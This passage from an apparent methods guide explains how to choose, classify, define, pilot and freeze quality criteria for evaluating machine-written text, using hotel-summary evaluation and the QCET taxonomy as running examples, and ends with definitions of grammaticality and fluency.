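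The researchers picked out 22 criteria that seemed to apply to any text. Five of them compared all 231 pairs and merged those that at least three people thought overlapped, which left 13. The panels then adapted the general criteria to five styles of writing (literary, scientific, journalistic, official and conversational) and again to individual tasks. This added 13 criteria for styles and 40 for tasks, which together make up about four fifths of the final 66. The booking site could do the same on a small scale by asking someone who writes hotel descriptions what each entry in a general list would mean for a three-sentence summary.

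A questionnaire that hasn't been adapted to the system can include questions that people can't answer. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026), patients at a primary care clinic rated their conversations with an AI system, partly with an existing patient questionnaire. On four of the questionnaire's items, including whether the patient would be willing to return, more than 20% of patients answered that they could not rate the system or that the item did not apply.

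### Deriving dimensions from readers' ratings

Readers may treat two properties on a list as the same thing, or distinguish qualities that the evaluator listed as one. Evaluators can use statistical methods to look for such patterns in readers' ratings. Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) did this for machine-written summaries and translations in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*.

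Their raters used a semantic differential, a technique from the 1950s in which each scale runs between two opposed adjectives, such as simple and complicated. The team began with about 40 adjective pairs for each kind of text and cut them to about 20 after a small group tried them out. In the main study, 425 people rated 40 summaries and 350 people rated 45 translations. Each person rated three texts, using a slider from 0 to 6 for every pair. The researchers discarded ratings from people who rushed or gave a text the same score on every pair, which left 10 to 20 usable ratings for each text.

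They then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved quantities that could explain why some ratings rise and fall together. For a text's rating $x_j$ on adjective pair $j$, the model is

$$x_j = \lambda_{j1} f_1 + \lambda_{j2} f_2 + \dots + \lambda_{jm} f_m + e_j$$

Here $f_1$ to $f_m$ are the factors, and $e_j$ is the part specific to that pair, including noise. Each loading $\lambda$ measures how strongly the rating depends on a factor. If readers tend to call the same texts precise, complete and logical, one factor with high loadings on those three pairs may explain the pattern.

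The researchers dropped pairs that the factors explained poorly or that loaded about equally on two factors. They kept eight pairs and four factors for each kind of text, and named each factor based on its adjectives.

| Texts | Dimension | Adjective pairs (positive end) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Linguistic logic | precise, complete, coherent, logical | 54.4% |
| Summaries | Complexity | simple, straightforward | 14.3% |
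| Summaries | Clarity | unambiguous | 10.6% |
| Summaries | Predictability | predictable | 2.6% |
| Translations | Precision | unambiguous, precise, complete, clear | 53.2% |
| Translations | Complexity | direct, simple | 8.4% |
| Translations | Grammaticality | grammatical | 10.5% |
| Translations | Transparency | neat | 8.0% |

In a follow-up study with new raters, the team kept only the strongest adjective pair for each dimension. The new scores correlated at about 0.8 with the old ones, so four questions can substitute for the longer questionnaire.

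The dimensions partly reflect the researchers' choices, because factor analysis can only group the adjectives it is given. The researchers chose these with linguists, based on errors in the texts. They also told raters to disregard content as far as possible, so truth and usefulness were unlikely to emerge as dimensions. "Complete" was grouped with "precise" and "logical", and probably described the phrasing more than the coverage of the source. The booking site would not learn from a study like this that A leaves out the lift.

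For each kind of text, two of the four dimensions also rest on a single adjective pair, so the analysis adds little beyond the adjectives themselves. One dimension accounts for over half the variance for both kinds of text, which suggests that readers mostly formed one general impression. The team may have strengthened that pattern by deliberately including good and bad texts. The texts also came from older systems, and today's more uniformly fluent ones might yield different dimensions. The method works best once the booking site already has a list of properties and wants to know, for example, whether travellers can tell "warm" from "inviting".

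### When readers, clients and developers disagree

Different sources will put conflicting properties on the list. In the study with dietitians and teachers, one dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term "glycemic index", while a criterion generated by a language model required them to explain how glycemic index relates to refined grains. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, but a model-generated criterion required the remaining steps too. People who judge the same texts can also differ. At the primary care clinic, clinicians tended to rate the AI system's conversations more favourably than patients did on the criteria both groups used.

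Developers in the university team that Szymanski and colleagues followed looked for criteria that would separate one model from another. This is sensible for choosing a model, but it can exclude properties on which all the candidates do well. Grammaticality won't separate A from B, for example, but travellers would notice if a later version produced ungrammatical text.

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes disagreement within a single group. The researchers held workshops with 27 people (blind and partially sighted people in the UK, and residents of two Indian states) on what makes a picture of an object from their culture appropriate. Participants disagreed about 33% of the pictures. The researchers left the most contested criteria out of their rubrics, such as whether a guide cane may have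 red reflective tape, and acknowledged that this risks repeating the dominant view. A long list can avoid that risk because, unlike a rubric, it doesn't have to produce a single verdict. The booking site can keep both sides of a dispute and note who holds each view.

The workshops also showed that facts alone cannot settle some questions. Braille notetakers, electronic devices for reading and writing braille, come with either a braille or an ordinary keyboard, so a picture showing either is accurate. Blind participants consistently preferred the braille keyboard, partly because it fitted their campaign for more public spending on accessible technology. A rubric that a language model drafted on its own called for a display that gives visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person.

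A majority vote can't settle whose views matter. Most travellers can manage the stairs, so a survey of the average traveller might rank the lift near the bottom, but a few guests can't stay at a hotel without one. The site pays for the evaluation and will make the final choice. But if it wants to claim that one system writes better summaries for travellers, its list needs to include the properties that matter to travellers, even those that hotel owners would rather leave off.

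### The long list for the hotel summaries

Suppose the site has interviewed travellers, hotel owners and its own staff, marked the errors in the summaries for 100 listings, gone through a published list and run a small study with adjective pairs. It might end up with these 17 candidate properties. The names and meanings are provisional, some entries overlap, and the two about tone contradict each other.

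| Candidate property | Rough meaning so far | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the listing | States nothing that the listing doesn't support | Error analysis |
| Truth about the hotel | Still correct when the listing is out of date | Error analysis; customer service |
| Completeness | Contains the facts a traveller needs | Travellers |
| Warnings | Mentions drawbacks such as the missing lift | A traveller who can't climb stairs |
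| Appropriateness | Suits someone who is choosing a hotel | Travellers; published list |
| Fluency | Reads smoothly | Published list |
| Grammaticality | Contains no language mistakes | Published list |
| Naturalness | Sounds as if a person wrote it | Published list; marketing staff |
| Simplicity | Takes little effort to read | Adjective ratings |
| Clarity | Has one possible meaning, for example on what the price covers | Adjective ratings |
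| Predictability | Gives the same kind of information in the same order for every hotel | Adjective ratings; travellers comparing hotels |
| Length | Fits on a phone screen | Developers |
| Inviting tone | Makes the hotel sound attractive | Hotel owners |
| Plain tone | Avoids advertising language | Travellers |
| Variety | Doesn't describe every hotel in the same phrases | A manager scrolling through results |
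| Even treatment | Describes comparable hotels equally favourably | Hotel owners |
| Usefulness for booking | Leads to fewer regretted bookings | Customer service |

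## Writing a definition that evaluators can apply

The booking site's long list gives each candidate property a rough definition of a few words, such as "avoids advertising language" for plain tone. Raters who had only those words would fill in the rest themselves, as the two colleagues did when they rated completeness. Before anyone scores a summary, the site needs definitions that different people apply in the same way. The first step is to decide what sort of property each candidate is.

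### Three questions to ask about a property

*Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods* (Belz, Mille and Howcroft, 2020) proposed three questions for classifying any property. *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025), which presents the QCET taxonomy, kept these questions and added one possible answer.

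Part of defining a property is deciding whether it concerns the text's form, its content, or the text as a whole. Form is how the text expresses its content, including its spelling, word order and level of formality. Content is what the text conveys, such as its topic or the facts it reports. Raters judge the text as a whole when a fault in either form or content would count against it.

A definition should state what raters judge the text against, which you can check by asking what they need to do the job. They may need only the text, or also its input, which here is the hotel listing. They may need target texts, such as summaries by a copywriter. QCET added this category, which includes BLEU. Or they may need something outside the system, such as a traveller who is trying to book.

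For a correctness property, evaluators can say in advance that a perfect text has no errors of a kind they can count, such as misspellings. They can't define a perfect text for a goodness property, because a text without a single awkward passage might still flow better, so raters can only tell which of two texts is better. More of a feature is not always better, since jokes suit a story generator but not a program that writes nursing reports.

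Here is how some of the site's candidates come out:

| Candidate property | Form, content or whole | Judged against | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the listing | Content | The listing | Correctness |
| Truth about the hotel | Content | The hotel itself | Correctness |
| Grammaticality | Form | The text alone | Correctness |
| Clarity | Whole | The text alone | Goodness |
| Usefulness for booking | Whole | Travellers' bookings | Goodness |
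| Length | Form | The text alone | Feature |
| Inviting tone, plain tone | Form | The text alone | Feature |

Inviting tone and plain tone are two ends of one feature, though they looked like contradictory entries. The site needs a single definition and a decision about which end to prefer. Belz, Mille and Howcroft found the same relation between one study's "text complexity" and another's "simplicity". Agreement with the listing and truth about the hotel differ only in what the rater checks the text against.

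Researchers can use the same questions to classify published evaluations. Belz, Mille and Howcroft classified three that reported fluency. One team had measured the goodness of the form and another its correctness. The third team, working on question generation, wanted questions that follow the grammar and accord "with the correct logic", which combined three classes of property in one score.

Some properties are hard to classify. Belz, Mille and Thomson report that they could easily tell form from content, apart from a few edge cases. Coherence seems to be one of those, since they describe it as a property of the whole text but classify it under content. The site should therefore write down its answers with the definition, so that others can dispute them. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) provides a form for this, which repeats the three questions for up to ten properties.

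### Looking a property up in QCET

Belz, Mille and Thomson built QCET (Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy) from evaluations that other researchers had run. They started with the 71 properties that Howcroft and colleagues had distilled from 478 evaluations, revised them, and added others they knew from their own work on metrics and human evaluation. They kept a property only if they could find a published evaluation that had measured it. They then read 120 randomly chosen papers from the 2022 to 2024 meetings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. These papers contained 455 more evaluations, for a total of 933, and yielded 19 new properties, which brought the taxonomy to 114.

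To decide whether two evaluations measured the same property, they asked of each, "What does this evaluation consider a better system to be?" One study timed eight people booking flights through a dialogue system. Another timed 200 paid participants on searches that other people had found difficult. In both, a better system lets people finish sooner, so both belong under Task Completion Speed. The number of people and the kind of task are part of the experimental design and don't change the property being measured.

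Belz, Mille and Thomson take the small number of late additions as a sign of reasonable coverage. Yang and colleagues used an earlier version of the list, with 111 entries, to sort the property names in their much larger survey, and had to add six. Both results suggest that the list covers most of what researchers evaluate. But it can't include properties that no researcher has evaluated yet, and travellers may care about some of those.

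Each entry in the taxonomy has a name, a definition, a published example, sample questions for raters and sometimes explanatory notes. It also has a code that records its place in the tree. The code for grammaticality is QOC-f-1, which stands for quality, output in its own right, correctness, form, first entry. To look up an existing evaluation, the reader collects the property's name, its definition and the question that raters answered. If these conflict, the reader goes by the question, because that is what raters responded to. The reader then goes down the tree, choosing first what raters judged the text against, then the type of quality (such as correctness), then whether they judged form, content or the whole text, and compares the entries on that branch.

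Agreement with the listing leads to a branch with two entries that fit, Absence of Additions and Consistency with Input. A summary that mentions a pool that isn't in the listing makes an addition, and one that gives the price as €59 instead of €95 is inconsistent. The site's rough meaning, "states nothing that the listing doesn't support", covers both, but the site may prefer to count them separately. Belz, Mille and Thomson discuss a very similar case, a 2024 study of automatic highlights for accommodation listings. The study assessed both properties, along with grammaticality, informativeness and clarity, and controlled the length of the highlights without scoring it.

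QCET's entries seldom give a rater enough to work from. Its definition of Clarity says that a better system produces clearer outputs, but doesn't explain what "clear" means. The site can take the name and class from QCET, but it has to write the rest.

### What a written definition needs

In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) discuss political scientists who use language models to label news articles, and distinguish three levels of definition. The least detailed is a label alone, as in "Is this a protest?" A dictionary definition adds a general meaning, and a stipulative definition fixes the meaning for one purpose. For example, the makers of ACLED, a widely used data set on political violence, count an event as a protest only if at least three people take part in person and in public without using violence, although others may use violence against them.

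A better AI judge can't make up for a thin definition. Suppose the site wants to know what share of A's summaries contain advertising language. An AI judge labels all $N$ summaries, and people label a random $n$ of them. A recent statistical method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average and subtracts its average error on the summaries that people labelled:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(C, X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(C, X_j) - Y_j\bigr)$$

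Here $f(C, X_i)$ is the judge's label for summary $X_i$ under definition $C$, with 1 for advertising and 0 for none, and $Y_j$ is the human label. Suppose the judge finds advertising in 70% of all the summaries. It also finds advertising in 70% of the hand-labelled summaries, but people find it in 60% of them. The corrected share is 70 − 10 = 60%. Now suppose the site meant to count words like "charming" but left that out of the definition, and the share by its intended meaning is 80%. The correction moves the estimate further from the truth, because the people used the same incomplete definition. In Halterman and Keith's simulations, more accurate models reduced the scatter of the estimates but did not remove this bias either.

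A usable definition first specifies the unit of text to evaluate, which may be a word, a sentence, a summary or a whole batch. Variety, for example, can only be judged across many summaries. Ruan and colleagues give an invented example of a guideline that uses the wrong unit. It has raters score each sentence of a summary and add up the scores, even for coherence, which depends on how the sentences fit together.

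Scope and exclusions then specify what counts and what doesn't. Exclusions matter most when two properties are similar. Hu and colleagues wrote several versions of a definition of grammaticality, and the fuller ones include an instruction to look for errors in a text "regardless of its content and meaning". Without those words, a rater might mark down a grammatical sentence for being false.

If a property has sub-parts, the definition should list them and explain how they combine. In QCET, a coherent text must order its content sensibly and link one point to the next, but a text that does both can still lack coherence. A rater who knew only the two sub-parts might give such a text full marks.

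A definition needs rulings on borderline cases, and examples that show raters how to apply them. Halterman and Keith list questions that annotators ask in a first trial, such as whether labour strikes count as protests and how many people make a protest. Ruan and colleagues found that published guidelines written by people neglected borderline cases more often than guidelines they had GPT-3.5 write, but the GPT-3.5 guidelines were more often needlessly rigid. More than half of the GPT-3.5 guidelines had some defect, a smaller share than among the published guidelines.

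A definition should not include the method of measurement. Belz, Mille and Howcroft cite a study that defined "productivity" as the amount of text a translator could produce in a given time with and without the system's help. They interpret the property as the overall quality of the translations, and the translator's speed as a way of measuring it. If the site defined clarity as the time a traveller needs to read a summary, it could no longer test whether reading time is a good measure of clarity.

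### Repairing "avoids advertising language"

Suppose two people check A's second sentence, about "a generous breakfast" and "many charming streets", with only the rough meaning to guide them. One marks it as advertising. The other thinks that "generous" describes the portions and lets it pass. Neither has made a mistake, because nothing in the definition rules on the case. A repaired definition might look like this:

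| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Class | Form; judged from the text alone; a feature. The site wants the plain end because travellers use the summaries to rule hotels out. |
| Unit | One sentence of a summary |
| Scope | A sentence is promotional if it praises the hotel, its staff or its surroundings in words that a traveller could not check. |
| Exclusions | False claims (they belong to agreement with the listing); long or awkward sentences (simplicity) |
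| Sub-parts | Empty praise ("charming"), promised feelings ("a truly memorable stay"), scene-setting ("nestled in the heart of"). One is enough. |
| Borderline cases | "Generous breakfast" counts. "Four-star" doesn't, because it is an official rating. "Award-winning" counts unless the sentence names the award. |
| Examples | Promotional: "a warm welcome awaits you here". Plain: "there is no lift". |

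Under this definition, all three of A's sentences are promotional and none of B's are. If a rater doesn't mark "generous" as promotional, the site can now identify that as an error.

Revising a definition can introduce new faults. Ruan and colleagues invent a guideline in which raters rank summaries for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence, with none of the terms explained. To fix it, they clarify that raters should judge all the summaries against the source review, add a rule for ties, and define each term in a line. But under their definition of fluency, raters check whether sentences are well written and grammatically correct, which are two different things. Anyone who revises a definition should therefore check it against the three questions again.

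### Concept specs, and a test of AI help

Some concepts take too many forms for a short table. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a structured format called a concept specification, or concept spec. It consists of patterns, each describing one way the concept appears in text. Each pattern has a template with blanks, called slots, a list of values that can fill each slot, definitions of key terms, and references to the theories that justify including the pattern.

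One of their patterns for hate-based rhetoric is text that directs a hateful expression at a target group. Values for the target group include religion and disability, and values for the hateful expression include slurs, negative stereotypes and comparisons of people with animals or disease. An annotator can record which values occur in a text instead of giving a general verdict. The site could define plain tone the same way, with one slot for the part of the stay that a sentence praises and another for the kind of praise.

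Writing such a spec by hand takes a lot of reading and discussion, so Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a language model could write the first draft. They produced three specs for each of two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. The first came from a single prompt that gave OpenAI's o3 the format and the criteria for a good spec. The second came from several AI agents that reviewed the literature, held a simulated discussion among experts, and then alternated between drafting and criticising the spec. For the third, which served as a comparison, the researchers converted a published paper's account of the concept into the format themselves.

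An expert on each concept scored its three specs from 1 to 5, taking about 15 hours:

| Concept and attribute | Single prompt | Several agents | From published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-based rhetoric: clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: link to observable text | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: fineness of distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Digital empathy: clarity | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Digital empathy: link to observable text | 4 | 3 | 2 |
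| Digital empathy: fineness of distinctions | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Clarity was the weak point. All three specs for hate-based rhetoric got the lowest possible score, and only one spec in the test scored above 2. The experts found circular definitions, such as one that explained race or ethnicity as references to groups by race and ethnicity. In one AI-written spec, the definition of "target group" listed several protected characteristics, but the slot's values omitted some of them and added migration status. Other definitions were search patterns for stock phrases like "here for you". A program can apply these easily, but they hardly explain emotional support.

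The scores don't support a confident ranking of the methods. Only one expert scored each concept, both experts were co-authors of the paper, and they could often recognise a method from its style, although they saw the specs in random order. The published papers weren't written for this format, so their low scores don't show how good human work is in general. The researchers also used only one model, which newer ones have since overtaken, and did not test whether better specs lead to better ratings. The study is more useful as a list of faults to look for in any draft. Its AI agents did have one clear advantage over the single prompt in that they recorded why the spec took the form it did.

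### Why definitions change once evaluators see texts

Even a careful definition tends to change once people apply it, a problem that *Who Validates the Validators?* named criteria drift. Most of the study's nine practitioners settled on criteria before grading anything. One of them later thought the study's tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples first. Several went back and changed grades they had already given.

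Sometimes a rule has two meanings that nobody notices until they lead to different grades for the same text. All nine practitioners wanted no hashtags among the names that the model extracted from tweets. But when a tweet contained #Nike, one wanted the model to leave Nike out, and another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. A program that searched for the symbol agreed with the second person's grades but not the first's. More grading wouldn't have fixed the program, because the written rule didn't settle which person was right.

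Drift can also come from the texts that raters read, as Szymanski and colleagues suspected in their study of dietitians and teachers. A rater who has read 40 of A's summaries may stop noticing the word "charming".

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle completely with more time, because new texts keep raising new questions, as new cases do for courts. Their sessions lasted about an hour, and only three participants went through a second round, so the study can't show how long criteria keep drifting.

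Defining the property first is still worthwhile, even though definitions drift. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists in education and healthcare who had to turn vague ideas, such as the authenticity of student writing, into something a model could predict. They seldom started from a definition. They tried one target, looked at the data, and switched to another if the first was too hard to predict or too expensive to collect. Some found solutions that planning would probably have missed. The danger is that the concept shrinks to whatever the data can support, as happened when health systems predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. The data scientists also had to rely on existing records, whereas the booking site can generate as many summaries as it likes, so it has much less reason to let convenience set the definition.

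### Piloting, revising and freezing

The site can use drift to improve its definitions as long as it makes the changes before the scores count. It might draw 30 summaries from both systems, hide which system wrote each one, and have at least two people rate them separately, noting every hesitation. People should do this even if an AI judge will do the final scoring. Halterman and Keith warn that language models "fail silently", giving plausible labels for undefined categories where a person would ask what the category means. For a property on a scale, *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) suggests comparing texts within and between score groups to see what the 3s have in common and what separates them from the 4s.

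Not every disagreement calls for new wording. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), on written rules for labelling documents with language models, recommends revising the rules only when evaluators find a recurring problem in the wording that they can repair. In one application, the rules for a catch-all category were too loose and its boundary with "assassination" was unclear, so both needed rewriting. If the rule is clear and the model misapplied it, evaluators record an error and leave the wording alone. If the human labels are inconsistent, they record that too and don't change the rule to reproduce them. For the site, evaluators can remind a rater who overlooks "nestled", but if several raters disagree about "award-winning", evaluators need to decide how the definition treats it.

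Revisions to a definition should come from actual cases. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) has a language model rewrite the definitions of labels for tutoring conversations after experts have ruled on disputed passages. The model may take examples only from those passages, and its instructions include "never write a rule you cannot point to in an answer". A person can do the same by noting beside each borderline case which summary raised it and who decided it. After each revision, raters should regrade the earlier summaries, as Shankar and colleagues recommend.

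The definition then has to stop changing. Suppose 60% of each system's summaries contain the word "charming" and no other promotional wording. The raters mark A's summaries first and fail that 60%, then decide that "charming" is harmless and fail none of B's. B now looks far better, although the two batches are equally plain. Before the pilot, the site should choose a stopping rule, for example that 30 fresh summaries have led to no further changes. Once the rule is met, the site should date and freeze the definition, then score summaries it did not use in the pilot. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for AI judges, includes questions about the stopping rule and about any changes to the criteria after tuning.

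If the site finds a serious gap after the freeze, it can finish with the frozen wording and report the gap, or it can revise the definition and rescore everything. Revising the definition without rescoring would repeat the mistake with "charming".

A frozen definition has no effect if the judge ignores it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 health conversations in which the researchers kept each answer the same but reversed the written criterion for judging it. A judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time, but the judge did so for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's. These figures may somewhat understate how well the judge followed the criteria, because a small language model wrote the reversed versions, and an answer can fail both a criterion and a badly written opposite. But the shortfall is large, and the site could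 easily run the same check by telling its AI judge to reward promotional sentences and seeing whether the ranking of A and B reverses.

### One standard list or local definitions

In 2020, Belz, Mille and Howcroft thought a standard set of names and definitions was "unrealistic for now" because researchers were so used to tailoring evaluations to each project. By 2025, Belz and Mille had changed their minds. With Thomson, they argued that it was hard to see how researchers could resolve the confusion over names without a standard set.

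A standard list is mainly useful for comparing results. If the makers of A and B both report results for the same QCET entry, the booking site has some reason to compare them. Belz, Mille and Thomson also have regulators in mind. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models, and an inspector could look up each of a developer's tests in QCET and check the entries against the ones an official standard requires.

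The main argument for local definitions is that purposes differ. Halterman and Keith compared four established codebooks for labelling protests. A labour strike counts as a protest in one, doesn't count in another, and has its own subclass in a third. The fourth leaves strikes out for lack of resources. A sentence about angry young people smashing shop windows would get different labels depending on the codebook, and Halterman and Keith don't consider any of them more accurate. A researcher studying whether peaceful protest sways voters has to exclude the window-smashers, while one studying unrest has to include them.

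Different definitions of one concept can produce quite different labels. Agarwal and colleagues labelled the same texts with pairs of specs for the same concept and measured how much the labels from one spec reduced the uncertainty about the labels from the other. The reduction ranged from about an eighth for the worst pair, which defined digital empathy, to about half for the best, which defined hate-based rhetoric.

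A standard list also works only if people choose the same entry for the same evaluation. When Howcroft and colleagues sorted papers into their 71 properties, independent annotators agreed little better than chance. QCET's rule of classifying an evaluation by the question its raters were asked should help, but only where that question was recorded. Belz, Mille and Howcroft considered whether their original 27 classes (three answers to each of three questions) might be enough, with some adaptation to each task. They thought this might work for correctness and goodness, but saw a difficulty with features, because people could invent new ones almost without limit.

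An evaluation can use a standard name with a local definition. The site can report agreement with the listing as Consistency with Input, give the QCET code, and print its own definition underneath, including the ruling that "under €100" agrees with a listed price of €95. If a rival site reports a lower score for the same QCET entry because it treats "under €100" as an error, anyone who has both definitions can find the reason. If the local definition no longer fits the entry, the site should use a different name. A definition from another project also needs a pilot, because raters of hotel summaries will meet cases that did not come up in that project.

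## Defining fluency, grammaticality and naturalness

The booking site's long list has separate entries for fluency, grammaticality, naturalness and simplicity. All four concern a text's wording more than its facts, and evaluators often define one in terms of another. Belz, Mille and Howcroft quote one study that defined fluency as "proper, grammatical English", another that defined grammaticality in almost the same way, and a third that called a text natural if it was grammatical and fluent. If the site used these definitions, it would be paying raters to answer the same question three times. It needs definitions that allow a text to have one property and lack another.

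### Grammatical and acceptable sentences

Linguists distinguish between grammaticality, whether a sentence follows the rules of a language, and acceptability, whether speakers find it acceptable. Leivada and Westergaard (2020), in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*, treat grammaticality as a characteristic of the sentence itself and acceptability as a characteristic of the sentence as a speaker perceives it. The two usually, but not always, coincide.

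"Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" is grammatical. It has the same structure as "Cats dogs chase love fish", and means that dogs which other dogs follow also follow dogs. Speakers reject it because a run of identical words is hard to process. But people in experiments give high ratings to "More people have been to Russia than I have", which is ungrammatical. The first half starts a comparison between two numbers of people, and the second half supplies only "I". Most of the people who accepted this sentence in Leivada and Westergaard's own work had found a meaning for it, such as that the speaker is not the only person who has been to Russia.

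Acceptability comes in many degrees, but many linguists hold that grammaticality doesn't, because a sentence either breaks a rule or follows them all. That makes grammaticality a correctness property, so a summary with no errors gets the maximum score.

Nobody can look up the rules of grammar directly. Linguists infer them from what speakers accept, so Leivada and Westergaard ask how anyone could know about grammaticality except through acceptability. Evaluators have the same difficulty when they choose who should judge. QCET defines Grammaticality by native speakers' judgments, so only people can assess it, and has a separate entry for adherence to syntactic rules, which programs can also check. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, see no need for human raters, since a program can apply the rules. Relying on native speakers' judgments comes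 closer to measuring acceptability, because a speaker who gives "More people have been to Russia than I have" full marks correctly reports that it sounds acceptable but misses the error.

The site can avoid much of this by adopting an existing grammar of English and counting an error only when a rater can point to the words and supply a correction. It also has to decide which errors count. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, a scoring guide for written explanations, found grammaticality "surprisingly hard to define" because linguists' definitions were too abstract to use and most language technology researchers assumed everyone knew what it meant. They settled on Hu and colleagues' definition, which counts misspellings and wrong word combinations as errors. QCET gives spelling its own entry. The site can count spelling under grammaticality or separately, as long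 as it writes down which.

How likely a language model estimates a sentence to be is different from whether the sentence is grammatical. "The hotel has a walrus" is grammatical but improbable. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains that a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar, so a ranking by probability mixes grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Comparing probabilities makes more sense for two sentences with the same message, such as "The hotel has a lift" and "The hotel have a lift". Likelihood and grammaticality can also be distinguished inside a language model. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal states, predicted grammaticality better than the model's own probabilities did.

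### Dialect, chat and headlines

Evaluators must decide whose rules apply before they count grammatical errors. In African American English, "The lift broken" can mean that the lift is out of order now, and "The lift be broken" that it often is. Both sentences are grammatical in that variety, but a rater who considers only standard English would mark each as an error and miss the difference in meaning, which matters to a guest who uses a wheelchair.

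Recent studies specify which variety of English they evaluate. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the dialect as a linguistic tradition of its own and compares how models and people use it. *EnDive* (2025), a benchmark across dialects of English, prompts a language model to score grammar, word choice and flow in the relevant dialect from 1 to 7. The prompt also tells the judge to "keep meaning in mind", so a fluent text that changed the meaning could receive a lower fluency score.

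A text can also get a dialect wrong. The annotator guidelines in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) mention dialect features that are misused or piled up in a way no real speaker would use them. Annotators answer one question about whether a text keeps the writer's dialect and style, and they judge meaning and flow separately. They ignore capital letters and punctuation, which makes sense for social media posts but less so for a hotel page.

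The type of text matters too. A traveller who asks a hotel's chat assistant "Is there a lift?" can get the good answer "No, sorry", which is not a full sentence. "Hotel Linden to open rooftop bar" would look odd in a letter but follows the conventions of headlines, which leave out articles and forms of "to be". Requiring full sentences everywhere would penalise both examples, along with the site's own page headings.

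For the summaries, the site might therefore write: "A sentence is grammatical if it breaks no rule of standard British English as used in short web texts. Fragments such as 'No lift' are allowed. Spelling mistakes, awkward phrasing, false statements and words from another regional variety, such as 'elevator', are not grammatical errors." Under this definition, A's and B's summaries of the Hotel Linden contain no grammatical errors.

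### What people have meant by fluency

Researchers had given fluency as many as 15 meanings in the papers that Howcroft and colleagues read. Liang and Li show where some of the confusion comes from. They read 105 papers on chatbots from 2016 to 2020, and collected definitions from dictionaries and language teaching as well:

| Where the wording comes from | Wording | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
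| Cambridge dictionary | the ability to use a language "easily, well, and quickly" | A person's skill |
| British Council, for teachers | communicating "without too much stopping or hesitating" | A speaker's pauses |
| Chatbot paper | "the grammatical correctness of responses" | Grammaticality |
| Chatbot paper | "Could you understand the responses?" | Understandability |
| Chatbot paper | "how likely the generated response is from human?" | Human-likeness |

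Nearly half of the chatbot papers that reported fluency had measured grammaticality or naturalness instead. Several of the sources on language learning distinguish fluency from accuracy, and one states that a fluent speaker may make occasional mistakes, but the chatbot researchers often used "fluency" to mean accuracy.

People who score language tests avoid the problem by splitting the judgement up. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which studies how non-native English affects people's results with language models, calls fluency a "multidimensional spectrum". It counts spelling, grammar and style errors with a rule-based checker, and uses an AI judge to score content, organization, vocabulary, language use and mechanics separately from 1 to 4, following an established rubric for learners' essays. The separate scores show where a text falls short. But the rubric includes content, so it measures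 something broader than what most people mean by fluency.

Many recent rubrics for machine-written text combine several properties in a single fluency score. In *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, the reasons for a low fluency score include grammatical errors, disconnected ideas, wordiness and the wrong regional word, such as "lift" for "elevator". *MMLU-ProX* (2025), a set of translated exam questions, reserves its top fluency score for text in a refined style that suits professional or formal contexts. That may be right for exams, but a hotel summary would lose marks for a friendly tone. The *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) guidelines define fluent questions as easy to read and free of phrasing that "might indicate machine generation or a non-native speaker".

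Some evaluators have abandoned the term "fluency". Galvan-Sosa and colleagues dropped it from their guide because the best definition they found overlapped with grammaticality and conciseness. They had found that raters in machine translation studies almost never received a definition and had to rely on intuition. Liang and Li recommended replacing the term with "readability", arguing that fluency describes a speaker's ability, not the quality of a single response.

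### Fluency as the reader's progress through a text

Liang and Li's objection applies to definitions of fluency borrowed from speaking. A finished text contains no hesitations, but readers may hesitate over it, so fluency can be defined by their experience instead. Belz, Mille and Thomson do this in QCET, where a fluent text is one that people take in easily, without anything making them pause.

A text can be free of errors and still not be fluent in this sense. "The guest the porter the manager had hired helped left" is grammatical, but almost everyone has to read it twice to see that the manager hired a porter, the porter helped a guest, and the guest left. Fluency is also a goodness property, so a copywriter could make even a summary that nobody stumbles over more fluent.

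Errors don't always harm fluency either. Most readers would read smoothly past the missing verb in "The guest the porter the manager had hired left", a kind of mistake that Leivada and Westergaard report from real speech as well as from experiments. These readers would do so partly because they don't notice that the sentence never says what the porter did.

A definition for the booking site could look like this:

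| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Class | Goodness; judged from the text alone; wording only. (QCET's Fluency covers the text as a whole.) |
| Unit | The whole summary, since a monotonous rhythm shows only across sentences |
| Scope | A traveller can read the summary once, at an even pace, without stopping or going back because of the wording. If two summaries both allow this, the one whose sentences lead into each other better is more fluent. |
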